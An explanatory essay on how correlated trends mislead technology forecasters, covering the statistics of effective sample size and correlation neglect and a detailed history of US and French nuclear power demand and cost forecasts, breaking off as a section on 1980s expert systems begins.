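# How Trend Extrapolation Across Correlated Indicators Misleads Technology Forecasters

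## Why several agreeing trends can amount to one piece of evidence

Trend extrapolation is a method of forecasting that assumes a measured quantity will keep changing as it has so far. If the price of a battery has fallen by a tenth every year for a decade, the forecaster predicts the price in five years by assuming the same yearly fall. The measured quantity is called an indicator, and it can be a cost, a speed, a test score, or anything else that people take as a sign of how a technology is progressing. Part of the method's appeal is that it needs little theory, since a forecaster can extend the trend without knowing why the price is falling.

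A single trend is weak evidence about a date ten or twenty years away, so forecasters look for more trends, and they usually find some. The price is falling, performance is rising, companies are entering the field, investment is growing, and each of these seems to confirm the rest. How much they do so depends on why they agree. If each trend has its own cause, any of them could have gone the other way, so their agreement is informative. But they may all share one cause, such as a flow of money, a physical rule that ties speed and cost to size, or a single breakthrough whose consequences are still unfolding. A shared cause moves several indicators at once while it lasts, and when it ends they are all liable to stall in the same few years. Around 1970, the planners of American nuclear power could point to rising electricity demand, rising reactor orders and ever larger reactors. When growth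 in demand slowed after 1973, the orders collapsed.

Forecasters combine trends in two ways, which involve different arithmetic. Corroborating trends are those they present as separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. For example, trends in cost, efficiency and sales might each suggest that a technology will overtake its rival by about 2040. Component trends are those they multiply or chain together to produce one forecast. To forecast how much computation an industry will buy, for instance, they might multiply projected spending by projected computation per dollar. Forecasters who overlook a shared cause will overestimate the strength of the evidence from corroborating trends and predict too narrow a range of outcomes from component trends.

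### The effective number of indicators

Suppose a forecaster has n indicators, and each yields its own estimate of the same quantity, such as the year in which solar power becomes cheaper than coal. Each estimate has a forecast error, the difference between the predicted and actual values. For simplicity, assume that the errors average out to zero and have the same variance σ², which is the average squared error. The error correlation, ρ, measures how much the estimates err together. If ρ = 0, the error in one estimate gives no information about the others, and if ρ = 1, all the estimates miss by the same amount in the same direction.

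When ρ lies between 0 and 1, each error splits into two parts. One part is common to all the estimates and has variance ρσ². The other is peculiar to each estimate and has variance (1 − ρ)σ². If the forecaster averages the n estimates, the peculiar parts partly cancel, as independent errors do, while the common part passes straight through:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

How many fully independent estimates would do equally well? The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of indicators:

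effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five indicators at ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.19, independent indicators. Adding more with the same correlation hardly helps, because as n grows the formula approaches 1/ρ, which here is 1.25.

| Error correlation ρ | Worth of 5 indicators | Worth of 20 indicators | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
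| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

The row for 0.2 is perhaps more disturbing, because many analysts would ignore so small a correlation, yet it makes twenty charts worth about four independent ones. Five independent indicators reduce the typical size of the error (the standard deviation) by 55 per cent compared with one, while five indicators at ρ = 0.8 reduce it by 8 per cent.

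Real indicators differ in quality, and some pairs are more closely linked than others, so the formula is only a guide to the size of the effect. The general result comes from decision analysis. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) modelled information sources whose estimation errors have a joint distribution, focusing on the multivariate normal, which extends the bell curve to many variables. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on its precision tend to be "remarkably low". In their model, the value of each extra source can also drop very quickly, and the total can level off well below the value of perfect information. Analysts found this hard to believe. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) still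 called the answer surprising, and tried to explain intuitively why an additional expert whose opinions correlate with those already at hand usually brings very little new information.

Correlated indicators are still useful for establishing what is happening now, because averaging them removes the errors peculiar to each. If five price indexes show a fall, prices are falling, whereas a fall in only one may be a fault in that index. But all five depend equally on whatever is pushing prices down, so they can't be used to tell whether it will still be there in ten years. Linked trends can therefore be strong evidence about the present and weak evidence about the future, and a forecaster who is rightly sure that prices are falling may not notice that whether they will keep falling is a separate question.

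### Double-counting in odds

Many forecasters reason from evidence to a probability without averaging anything, and the loss is then easiest to see in odds. For example, a claim might start with odds of 1 to 10 in its favour, a probability of about 9 per cent, before five signals arrive. Each signal is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, so on its own it would triple the odds.

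Suppose the odds that a forecast is right start at 1 to 10, and each of five signals, taken alone, would multiply them by three. If the signals are independent, the forecaster can multiply by three five times, which raises the odds to 24.3 to 1, a probability of 96 per cent. If all five reflect the same signal, the forecaster may multiply by three only once, which gives odds of 3 to 10, or 23 per cent. The same five charts can therefore make the forecast nearly certain or leave it more likely false than true, depending on whether the signals are independent, which the charts alone don't show.

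In intermediate cases, with normally distributed errors and five equally favourable readings, the correct multiplier is three raised to the power of the effective number. At ρ = 0.8, the multiplier is 3^1.19, or about 3.7, which gives a probability of 27 per cent.

Independent signals can still agree. Two good thermometers in the same room agree because both respond to the temperature, and signals for a true claim should agree for the same reason. Multiplying the evidence from several signals requires them to be independent given whether the claim is true, so that whatever makes one signal misleading has no tendency to make the others misleading too. Two thermometers hanging over the same radiator don't meet this condition, because its heat makes both of them wrong about the room in the same way.

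Double-counting means treating one piece of evidence as several because it shows up in several indicators. Wittgenstein's example was a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites this example when discussing its own method, which combines many indicators into a probability of consciousness. The model treats the indicators under each heading as independent given the state of that heading. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic, since many of the indicators reflect capabilities with a common cause. It keeps the assumption because specifying how every indicator depends on every other is much harder, and each added parameter raises the risk of overfitting the model to accidents in the data. The model also groups related indicators under shared headings, which limits how far a duplicated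 indicator can push the result. A forecaster may therefore assume independence while knowing that it is false, which becomes a problem when the final percentage is reported without the assumption.

### How errors add in component trends

A forecaster who combines component trends by multiplying them needs to know how uncertain the product is. Suppose a forecast multiplies four factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that its true value has about two chances in three of lying between half and double the forecast (one standard deviation either way on a logarithmic scale). Measuring error in doublings is convenient because the errors add when the factors are multiplied. Each factor is then uncertain by one doubling.

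If the four errors are independent, some will be high and some low, and they partly cancel. Variances add, so the combined spread is the square root of 4, which is 2 doublings, or a factor of 4. If the errors are fully correlated, nothing cancels. When one factor is a doubling too high, so are the other three, and the combined spread is 4 doublings, or a factor of 16. For k factors with error correlation ρ, the general rule is:

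combined spread in doublings = √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, four factors have a combined spread of about 3.2 doublings, or a factor of 9. If two analysts use the same four trends and have the same central forecast of 1,000 units, the one who assumes independence reports a range of 250 to 4,000, while the one who assumes full correlation reports roughly 60 to 16,000.

A shared cause widens the range of likely outcomes in both directions, though people discussing failed forecasts often overlook this. It is no reason to lower the central estimate. Suppose a technology will arrive on time only if four trends all continue, and each has an even chance of continuing. If the trends are independent, the chance that all four continue is one in sixteen. If they either all continue or all stop, it is one in two. In that second case, an analyst who multiplies the four chances will be far too sceptical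 about on-time arrival. But it would be far too confident to treat on-time arrival as the only serious scenario, since all four trends are just as likely to stop.

The sign of the correlation also matters, as does the way the forecast combines the factors. If the forecast divides one quantity by another, a shared overestimate cancels out of the ratio. If an overestimate of one factor tends to go with an underestimate of another, as when two projects draw on the same fixed budget, ρ is negative and the true range is narrower than independence would imply. Analysts need to know what connects the factors to decide whether to widen or narrow the range.

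### Why past correlation is the wrong measure

All of these results depend on ρ. Correlating the historical figures for two indicators gives the wrong value for ρ, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate strongly, whether or not anything connects them.

The classic demonstration comes from the statistician Udny Yule's *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), which compared the share of marriages celebrated by the Church of England each year from 1866 to 1911 with the death rate for the same years. Both fell. Their correlation was 0.9512, and by the standard significance test, the odds against such a figure arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was a fluke that would vanish over a much longer period, though he could imagine an enthusiast arguing that scientific progress might have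 both drawn people away from the church and lengthened their lives.

Yule's explanation of the fluke is still useful. The standard test assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. In a trending series, each year's value is close to the previous year's, so 46 years of steady decline provide far fewer than 46 independent observations. To illustrate the problem, Yule drew two sine waves with the same period, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is exactly zero. Over a short stretch, however, both waves look nearly straight, and two nearly straight lines have a correlation close to +1 or −1. Yule calculated how often each correlation would appear in short samples taken at random points, and found that the values furthest from the true value of zero were the most common. Technology forecasters usually have a similarly short sample,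 a decade or two of data from a curve whose full shape they do not know.

Half a century later, Granger and Newbold (1974) measured the problem by simulation in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. Each series had 50 values. A standard test that should have found a false relationship 5 per cent of the time found one in 76 of 100 runs. When they used five unrelated random walks to explain a sixth, the test found a relationship in 96 runs. When they repeated both exercises on the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels, the false findings dropped to 8 and 6 per cent. They also cited a 1971 analysis that related British consumption to the money stock and one category of spending between 1947 and 1962. In levels, the corrected R² (the share of variation that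 the equation accounts for) was 0.99. In changes it was −0.03, so the equation accounted for none of the variation.

Granger and Newbold recommended working with changes when series are this smooth, though they said this was not a universal cure. They were also considering a more careful procedure, which was to model each series from its own past and then look for relationships among the parts those models don't explain. This is close to what a forecaster needs, because the unexplained part of each series is the error of a forecast that extrapolates it, and ρ in the formulas above is the correlation between such errors. Two indicators with a historical correlation of 0.99 might still be independent evidence if their departures from trend are unrelated.

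The opposite mistake is also possible, and for long-range forecasts it may be the worse one. Suppose two indicators both depend on a research budget that has grown by a steady 10 per cent a year for twenty years, and their small departures from trend come from unrelated measurement noise and accidents of timing. An analyst who follows the statisticians' advice will calculate an error correlation near zero and conclude that the two indicators are independent evidence. If the budget then stops growing, both forecasts will fail together. The past errors didn't reflect the shared dependence because the budget's growth rate had never varied, and no calculation on a record can detect a shared cause that held steady throughout it. Past errors are better evidence about ρ than past levels are, but a forecaster looking beyond the conditions of the record also has to judge what the trends depend on,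 and any remedy has to begin with that judgment.

### Whether people make this mistake

Experiments suggest that most people don't discount overlapping evidence, at least when the overlap is slightly complicated. Economists call this tendency to treat related pieces of information as independent "correlation neglect". The best-known test of it is Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019).

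Subjects estimated how many items were in an imaginary container, and Enke and Zimmermann paid them for accuracy. Their only information came from four computers, A to D, each of which drew an independent, unbiased but noisy estimate of the true number. All subjects saw A's estimate directly and received the other three through "intermediaries". In the control group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates from B, C and D unchanged. In the correlated group, each intermediary first averaged one of those estimates with A's. The experimenters told subjects exactly how this worked, so both groups had the same information. Anyone in the correlated group could recover B's estimate, for example, by doubling the first intermediary's report and subtracting A's estimate.

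In one round the four computers drew 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the correct estimate was their average, 7.75. Subjects in the correlated group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, and anyone who simply averaged those got about 9.9. That gives computer A's figure a weight of 62.5 per cent, when it should get 25. The true number was 10, so in this round the wrong method gave the better answer. Double-counting makes estimates depend too much on the repeated source, so they swing too far in both directions rather than consistently up or down. It also makes people too sure of their estimates. Someone who averages the four reports believes the result is as precise as four independent estimates, but by the earlier calculation of the effective number, it is only as precise as 2.3.

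Enke and Zimmermann calculated a neglect score for each subject, with 0 for someone who allows fully for the overlap and 1 for someone who ignores it. According to their appendix, the median score over ten rounds was 0.68 in the correlated group and 0.05 in the control group, with 47 subjects in each. They also fitted a statistical model with two types of subject, and estimated that about 17 per cent were almost perfectly rational and that the other 83 per cent had an average score of 0.79. The subjects in the correlated group did not improve from the first round to the last.

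When the experimenters tripled the stakes, the medians were practically unchanged at 0.65 and 0.02, so laziness was not the explanation. In another version, the intermediaries multiplied the figures by 1.5 before passing them on. Subjects corrected for that without difficulty, which shows they didn't just accept every number on the screen. They could correct for a known bias in a source, but not for one source's information being included in what other sources reported.

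Complexity did matter. When the experimenters kept the overlap but reduced the number of computers, the median score in the correlated group fell to 0.00, against 0.01 in the control. Individuals still varied widely around that median, so the simple version did not eliminate the error for everyone. A short note telling subjects to think carefully about what the intermediaries do worked nearly as well, bringing the median down to 0.09 in the full-sized task. Most people evidently can do the arithmetic but fail to see that the problem requires it.

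It is debatable how far this carries over to professional forecasters, who have more than five minutes and colleagues who may object. But the subjects had a diagram showing exactly which numbers contained A's estimate, and technology forecasters have no such diagram. Two further results from the same research suggest that a more realistic setting would not remove the bias. In the 2013 version of the study, subjects estimated German economic growth from newspaper articles about the forecasts of two research institutes. The forecasts were visibly linked, but many subjects still neglected the link. In an experimental market, traders with overlapping information bid prices too high when the repeated signal was high and too low when it was low, even though they learned the true value after every round.

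Overlap between sources of evidence causes two losses, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates in a mathematical model of a person who combines a private judgement with an AI system's advice. First, the advice adds less where it overlaps with the person's judgement, even for a perfect reasoner. Second, a person who takes agreement for independent confirmation counts the overlap twice. Better reasoning can recover only the second loss. Even a forecaster who handles five linked trends flawlessly therefore has little more evidence than one trend would provide.

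*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why the link between trends is so easy to miss. Contingent thinking means supposing that something unknown is true and working out what else would follow. The paper proves that, in its model, a person who does none of this will treat two unknowns as independent unless the information they already have connects them. This fits the forecaster's difficulty fairly well, because a row of rising charts doesn't show that they all depend on one budget. To find that out, a forecaster has to suppose that the budget has stopped growing and work out what each chart would then look like.

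## Nuclear power in the United States and France, 1962–1990

In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency responsible for developing civilian nuclear power, forecast the country's electricity demand to the end of the century. According to *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range American energy forecasts, the Commission's staff extended the historical growth in electricity demand, added optimistic projections of reactor costs, and used their own judgement to give nuclear power a growing share of the total. They wanted to sell reactors and argued that demand would keep growing.

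US utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, an article from the US Energy Information Administration. Orders then dwindled, and stopped after 1978. Utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

### The trends behind the forecasts

Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it every decade. Total energy use had risen in step with national output since the Second World War, and a growing share of that energy was going into power stations. The industry expected reactors to get cheaper because larger ones would cost less per kilowatt and builders would get better with repetition.

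The engineer Chauncey Starr turned some of these trends into long-range projections. He plotted energy use against gross national product, found a straight-line relationship, and assumed that gross national product would keep growing at its post-war rate. He also plotted the share of the country's primary energy (the energy in fuel and other sources before conversion) that was used to generate electricity. That share had been growing by 2.6 per cent a year, and at the same rate it would reach 50 per cent in 2000. Craig and colleagues point out that the share could not pass 100 per cent, and that Starr did not consider where the growth might end. At the same rate, it would have reached 100 per cent in about 2027.

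The charts about demand overlapped almost completely, so they gave a planner less support than it might have seemed. Energy use grew by roughly 3.6 per cent a year in the two decades before 1972. If energy use grows by 3.6 per cent and electricity's share of it by 2.6 per cent, the energy going into power stations grows by 6.3 per cent (1.036 × 1.026 = 1.063). That accounts for most of the 7 per cent growth in electricity demand. The demand chart was therefore nearly the product of the other two, and its agreement with them confirmed very little. The energy chart, in turn, followed national output. Forecasts based on these charts rested on just two assumptions, that the economy would keep growing at the same rate and that it would keep using energy in the same way.

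The expected savings on construction depended on demand as well. A utility can use a very large reactor only if its customers will soon need that much more power, and builders can learn from repetition only if orders keep coming. Cheap nuclear electricity was also a reason to expect electricity's share of energy use to keep rising. These trends reinforced one another while the economy grew steadily, but a long slowdown would weaken all of them.

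### How far the forecasts missed

In 1972 two government forecasters, Dupree and West, projected that Americans would use 201 exajoules of primary energy in 2000 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Actual use was 103 exajoules. Theirs was the last official forecast for 2000 before Arab oil producers imposed their embargo in 1973. In 1975 Dupree lowered the forecast to 172 exajoules, which was still more than 65 per cent too high. Starr had forecast a 50 per cent share for electricity, but the actual share was 33 per cent.

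Both forecasts were too high, so combining them multiplied the errors. The forecast for energy use was too high by a factor of nearly 2, and the forecast for electricity's share by a factor of 1.5. Together they implied that power stations would take in about 100 exajoules in 2000, about three times the true figure of about 34.

Forecasts of nuclear capacity also had to assume how much of the new generating capacity would be nuclear, and they missed by far more. Gielecki and Hewlett report that in 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission expected between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The country had 99 gigawatts in 1994 and about 98 in 2000, so the forecast was 8 to 15 times the actual figure. Overestimated demand for electricity accounts for a factor of roughly 3, which leaves a factor of 3 to 5 from overestimating nuclear power's share. The Commission's range was also too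 narrow, since its top was less than twice its bottom and actual capacity was about an eighth of the bottom.

A forecast can also appear accurate at first because its errors offset each other. In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future projected steady growth in energy use from 1960. The projection appeared correct in 1980 because energy use had grown faster than projected until 1970 and much more slowly afterwards. The projection for 2000, 141 exajoules, was 37 per cent too high, so the 1980 result was a poor guide to the method's reliability.

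The physicist Amory Lovins did better in 1976, when he sketched a low-energy future for the United States and got total energy use in 2000 almost exactly right. In his scenario, nuclear power supplied none of that energy and renewable sources supplied 26 per cent, but the actual shares were 22 and 7 per cent. He also had energy use falling at the end of the century, when it was rising. His success with the total was therefore partly luck, though he had based the scenario on many calculations of how much energy better engineering could save.

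A more convincing success came from the California Energy Commission, which looked into what was driving demand. By the late 1970s nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so the commission's analysts reasoned that a large source of past growth had run out and correctly predicted that electricity demand would grow more slowly. According to Craig and colleagues, a major weakness of trend projection is that it discourages this kind of search for underlying causes. The analysts could still have been wrong if people had built much larger houses or cooled them more, but they knew to watch for those changes.

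### What utilities expected reactors to cost

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) is the best record of the cost forecasts. It compares what utilities expected at the start of construction with what happened at 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest and inflation and so measure the labour, materials, equipment and land that went into a plant. All costs below are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt.

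| Construction start | Plants | Estimated cost | Realised cost | Estimated months | Realised months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

Plants begun in 1966–67 took seven and a half years to build and cost $623 per kilowatt, about twice the original estimate. Those begun in 1974–75 cost almost four times the estimate. Utilities raised their estimates over the years, but the estimates lagged behind actual costs. Utilities that started building in 1974–75, as the 1966–67 plants were coming into service, expected to pay $615 per kilowatt. They seem to have accepted what finished reactors had cost but assumed that costs would stop rising. So they were not extrapolating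 the cost trend, and their estimates would have been more accurate if they had.

Cost estimates rose too slowly even during construction. When the plants from 1974–75 were half complete, the average estimate was $1,132, less than half of the final cost. When they were 90 per cent complete, it was still 8 per cent too low.

The apparent improvement in the last row is probably partly due to how the agency chose its sample. It included only plants due to operate by the end of 1986, so a reactor begun in 1977 could appear only if it would take no more than about ten years to build. The agency also counted the latest cost estimates for eight unfinished plants in the last two groups as final costs. It suggested that experience might explain the shorter construction times after 1972, but listed this as an unanswered question.

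### Bigger reactors and slower building

The agency's results on plant size show how an expected saving can disappear when two quantities are linked. Other things being equal, including construction time, a plant 25 per cent larger cost 12 per cent less per kilowatt, which was the economy of scale the industry had counted on. But the larger plant also took 18 per cent longer to build, which was associated with a 22 per cent higher cost. Multiplying the two effects gives 0.88 × 1.22, or about 1.07, so the larger plant cost about 7 per cent more per kilowatt.

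Interest charges do not explain this, because overnight costs exclude them. The agency thought construction time was a proxy for things it could not measure, such as design changes, safety modifications during construction and falling productivity. It warned that building a plant faster would not by itself make it cheaper.

The utilities' estimates of construction time and cost showed no correlation from one utility to another, which suggested to the agency that they did not expect slower projects to be more expensive. Among actual outcomes, a 1 per cent longer construction period went with a 1.2 per cent higher cost. The agency attributed this partly to regulators changing the rules after the utilities had made their estimates, in ways nobody could have foreseen in detail. Still, a utility could have expected an eleven-year project to face more new rules than a five-year one without predicting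 any particular rule. By treating time and cost as separate risks, the utilities overlooked that the same problems would increase both.

The agency could not establish whether builders had learned from experience, because experience, the number of safety regulations and the date had all risen together. It tried to separate the effects of experience and regulation but failed. After allowing for other factors, it found that costs rose by about 9 per cent for each year later that construction started. If learning had lowered costs, regulation must have raised them by more than 9 per cent a year. Yule, and Granger and Newbold, described this problem with trending series.

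Utilities that managed construction themselves paid about 35 per cent less than those that hired outside managers. Their costs also fell relative to the others' as they gained experience, while plants built under outside managers showed no such benefit. Because learning depended on who managed construction, a forecaster could not safely apply one learning rate to the whole industry.

Averages across the industry could also hide learning within a particular design. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues checked for this in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), using the four standard American designs with more than 8 gigawatts of installed capacity. Costs rose for all four as utilities built more plants, and in three cases the first plant was the cheapest. Across 107 plants, overnight cost more than doubled with each doubling of cumulative capacity. An experience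 curve, which has described solar panels well for decades, would have wrongly predicted falling costs.

### The French programme

France had few of the conditions that might explain the American results. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), managed construction itself and ordered standard reactors in large batches, and regulation was stable. From the early 1970s to 2000, EDF built 58 pressurised-water reactors, which came to supply nearly 80 per cent of the country's electricity. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, calls this the most successful expansion of nuclear power in any industrialised country.

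French planners, like the Americans, overestimated demand. In 1973 the official commission on nuclear power expected the country to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000, but it used 300 and 430. The oil crisis that year made nuclear power a national priority, so the government sped up its reactor orders just as growth in demand was slowing. France ended up with far too many reactors. It exported about a fifth of its nuclear output and encouraged electric heating, which builders installed in two-thirds of new homes.

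Costs rose too, by a factor of about 3.5 per kilowatt in constant francs between the first reactors and the last, according to Grubler's best estimate. He had no figures for individual reactors, so he divided EDF's total construction spending for each year among the reactors then under construction, using several assumptions about how spending varies over a project. As part of its response to rising costs in the 1970s, EDF had moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300-megawatt ones, hoping for economies of scale. More complicated sites, longer construction and technical problems with the new designs more than cancelled the savings. Average construction time doubled from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last.

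The French programme also provides the most direct evidence that weak demand raised construction costs. Once EDF had more capacity than it needed, it spread its few remaining orders over more years to preserve jobs and skills. Grubler considers it plausible that this lengthened construction and raised costs, and former EDF insiders agreed, though scholars still debate the size of the effect. Overestimating demand could therefore lead forecasters to underestimate construction costs, even though the two forecasts appeared unrelated.

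How much French costs rose is in dispute. In 2012 the national audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published construction costs for each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used them to replace Grubler's estimates and found that costs had risen by a factor of about 1.5 between the first and last units. That figure depends on which pair is used as the endpoint. The first pair, at Fessenheim, cost €0.84 million per megawatt in 2010 prices, and the last, at Civaux, cost €1.25 million. The other pair of the same final design, at Chooz, cost €1.64 million, almost twice as much as Fessenheim.

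Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found fairly weak evidence of learning. Costs did not fall as EDF built more reactors in total, but they fell slightly as it repeated the same type. Reactor size, total experience and construction time had correlations of between 0.77 and 0.87 with one another, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects, the same problem the American agency had faced. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque therefore combined the variables into a few composite measures and estimated from those.

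Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object to the audit figures. They say that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, and reduced the interest that EDF had reported from €23 billion to €13 billion. The missing €10 billion matters for the trend only if it belonged mainly to later reactors, because an omission spread evenly over all the reactors would lower the total without changing the rate of increase. Interest does affect the trend, because it builds up during construction and the later reactors took twice as long to build. Grubler's total included interest, while Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used overnight costs, which exclude it, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. The evidence supports nothing more precise than a rise of between 1.5 and 3.5 times, but even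 the lower figure contradicts the expectation that costs would fall.

That reply was to a larger study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their findings from 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. They concluded that the United States was an outlier, and that costs had risen much more slowly in many other countries and fallen continuously in South Korea. They saw no inherent tendency for nuclear power to become more expensive.

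Koomey and colleagues reply that overnight costs leave out the expense of slow construction, and that early demonstration reactors are a poor guide to modern ones. In their reading of the same data, South Korea is the only country where costs have fallen in the modern era, and its figures come from the national utility without an independent audit. They also complained that they could not check the data, which the Breakthrough Institute's page now offers for download. Both sides agree that nuclear power has no single learning rate, which is what matters most to a forecaster. South Korea began by importing large foreign designs, and one company owns, designs, builds and operates its plants. Even if South Korea's costs fell as reported, American planners in 1970 had no grounds to expect the same from dozens of utilities buying customised reactors.

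### Regulation, promotion and the oil shocks

The oil embargo of 1973 and the second price shock in 1979, the usual explanation for the failure of the demand forecasts, account for only part of it. Growth in American electricity demand dropped to a few per cent a year, and utilities no longer needed so many new power stations of any kind. Nobody could have dated the embargo in advance, but knowing about it was not enough to fix the forecasts. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right, and still overestimated that year's energy use by more than 60 per cent. Like forecasters before the shocks, they assumed that past relationships between prices, income and energy use would hold, and did not allow for how far people would change the equipment they used.

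They also don't explain the cost overruns. Higher oil prices should have helped nuclear power, and in France they did speed up construction. By 1975, researchers at Harvard and MIT had already found that construction costs were rising two to three times as fast for reactors as for coal plants.

Supporters of nuclear power more often blame regulation, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. There is good evidence for part of this. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the cost increase for one common reactor design between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The government database they used listed new safety rules, and the resulting redesign and rework, among the main causes. But the accident came too late to explain the collapse in orders. The last American order dates from 1978, and Koomey and colleagues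 note that 40 per cent of the country's cancellations came before the accident.

Costs also differed between plants under the same regulator. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) starts from two official cost models of the same kind of reactor, both for plants entering service in 1987. The plant with median construction experience cost $2.53 billion before interest and took 98 months to build. The better-run plant cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months. The paper then divides blame for the difference among the regulator, designers, suppliers and others. Those shares depend heavily on the values chosen for each party's competence, so the gap between the two plants is the firmer evidence. Management evidently mattered a great deal, and French costs rose even without regulatory upheaval.

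A third explanation is that promoters of nuclear power misled everyone, including themselves. Komanoff (1985), a consultant who often testified against the industry, makes this case in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, an article written with some anger but specific in its claims. It quotes a 1978 book by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who complained of a "systematic confusion of expectation with fact" throughout the development of nuclear power. In their view, independent analysis of actual costs had been missing.

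Government forecasters relied on engineering estimates, which price a design item by item and add 10 to 15 per cent for surprises. Actual costs were rising by about 14 per cent a year after inflation, so each year used up an allowance meant for the whole project. Other organisations then repeated the estimates. In 1977 a group of academics convened by the Ford Foundation published an economic assessment favourable to nuclear power, using cost estimates from industry and government. The people who had made those estimates later cited the report as confirmation, thereby counting the same evidence twice.

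Komanoff also gives the example of Lewis Perl, a consultant to the utilities who fitted trends to reactor costs in 1978. All three curves he tried rose steeply when he used data only from finished plants. When he added the utilities' estimates for unfinished plants, the curves flattened, and he could argue that the direction of future costs was uncertain. The added data points made the sample look larger, but they were forecasts and contained the error he was trying to measure.

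Komanoff's own forecast, based only on finished plants, implied that reactors completed in the mid-to-late 1980s would cost between 1.75 and 2.65 times as much to build as coal plants. Reactors could compete only at ratios of up to about 1.4, and by 1985 the actual ratio was between 2.0 and 2.5. This single trend had predicted costs better than a large collection of agreeing estimates. The demand forecasters had erred by extending a trend without asking what sustained it, but the cost forecasters had erred by ignoring a trend that was already visible, so extrapolation was not the common fault in this history.

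Promotion helps explain why warnings about cost had so little effect, but it can't account for the forecasts of total energy use. Dozens of groups made such forecasts in the 1970s, many with nothing to sell, and actual use in 2000 was at the very bottom of their range. The forecasts' shared dependence on economic growth and unchanged habits better explains this result. High costs most likely came from a combination of changing rules, ever larger designs and weak management, each of which made the others worse by slowing construction. Demand and cost therefore had partly separate causes in the United States, but they were still linked because the savings that the industry expected from size and repetition required orders that only rapid growth in demand could justify.

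### Learning and size in current projections

The assumption that has survived best is that building reactors repeatedly lowers their cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that official guidelines for estimating nuclear costs still assumed this as of 2020. An international forum on advanced reactors recommended assuming that costs fall by 6 per cent with each doubling of capacity after the first 8 gigawatts. Other published rates ranged from 1 to 10 per cent. In the United States, however, costs rose for designs that had passed the same threshold.

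Newer cost models include more of the conditions that learning requires. Forsyth and colleagues explore how costs might fall over a series of reactors, using a tool that the Idaho National Laboratory released in 2024. Users must specify how complete the design is before construction starts, how standard it is from site to site, and how competent the builders are. The tool also corrects an old mistake by including the effects of rework, low productivity and late deliveries on both cost and construction time, as well as the interest that delay adds. Such a model can show the conditions under which costs would fall, but a forecaster still has to judge whether real projects will meet them. Recent projects in the United States, France, Finland and Britain have often cost more than twice their original estimates.

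Some designers now propose small modular reactors built largely in factories, giving up the savings that planners in the 1960s expected from larger reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque saw this as a reasonable response to the French experience, since large reactors had been slow and complicated to build. Forecasters usually assign these small designs the highest learning rates because they expect workers to learn faster in factories than on construction sites. That may well be true, but this learning requires a long run of similar orders, so a forecast of cheap small reactors also includes a forecast of demand.

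## Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project, 1980–1993

Forecasters of artificial intelligence in the early 1980s had a few years of data and a small number of working programs, whereas the nuclear planners of 1970 had decades of figures on electricity demand. Yet almost everything the AI forecasters could count was rising. Companies were starting to use the programs, investors were founding firms to sell them, and the governments of Japan, the United States and Britain were paying for research into better ones. The commercial trends turned down in 1987 and 1988, and American government spending on the field fell soon afterward.

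### Rules taken from specialists

Expert systems are programs that give advice on one subject by applying if-then rules that their builders collect from specialists. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems*, a text from a mid-1980s exhibition, said that one program might hold hundreds or thousands of rules.

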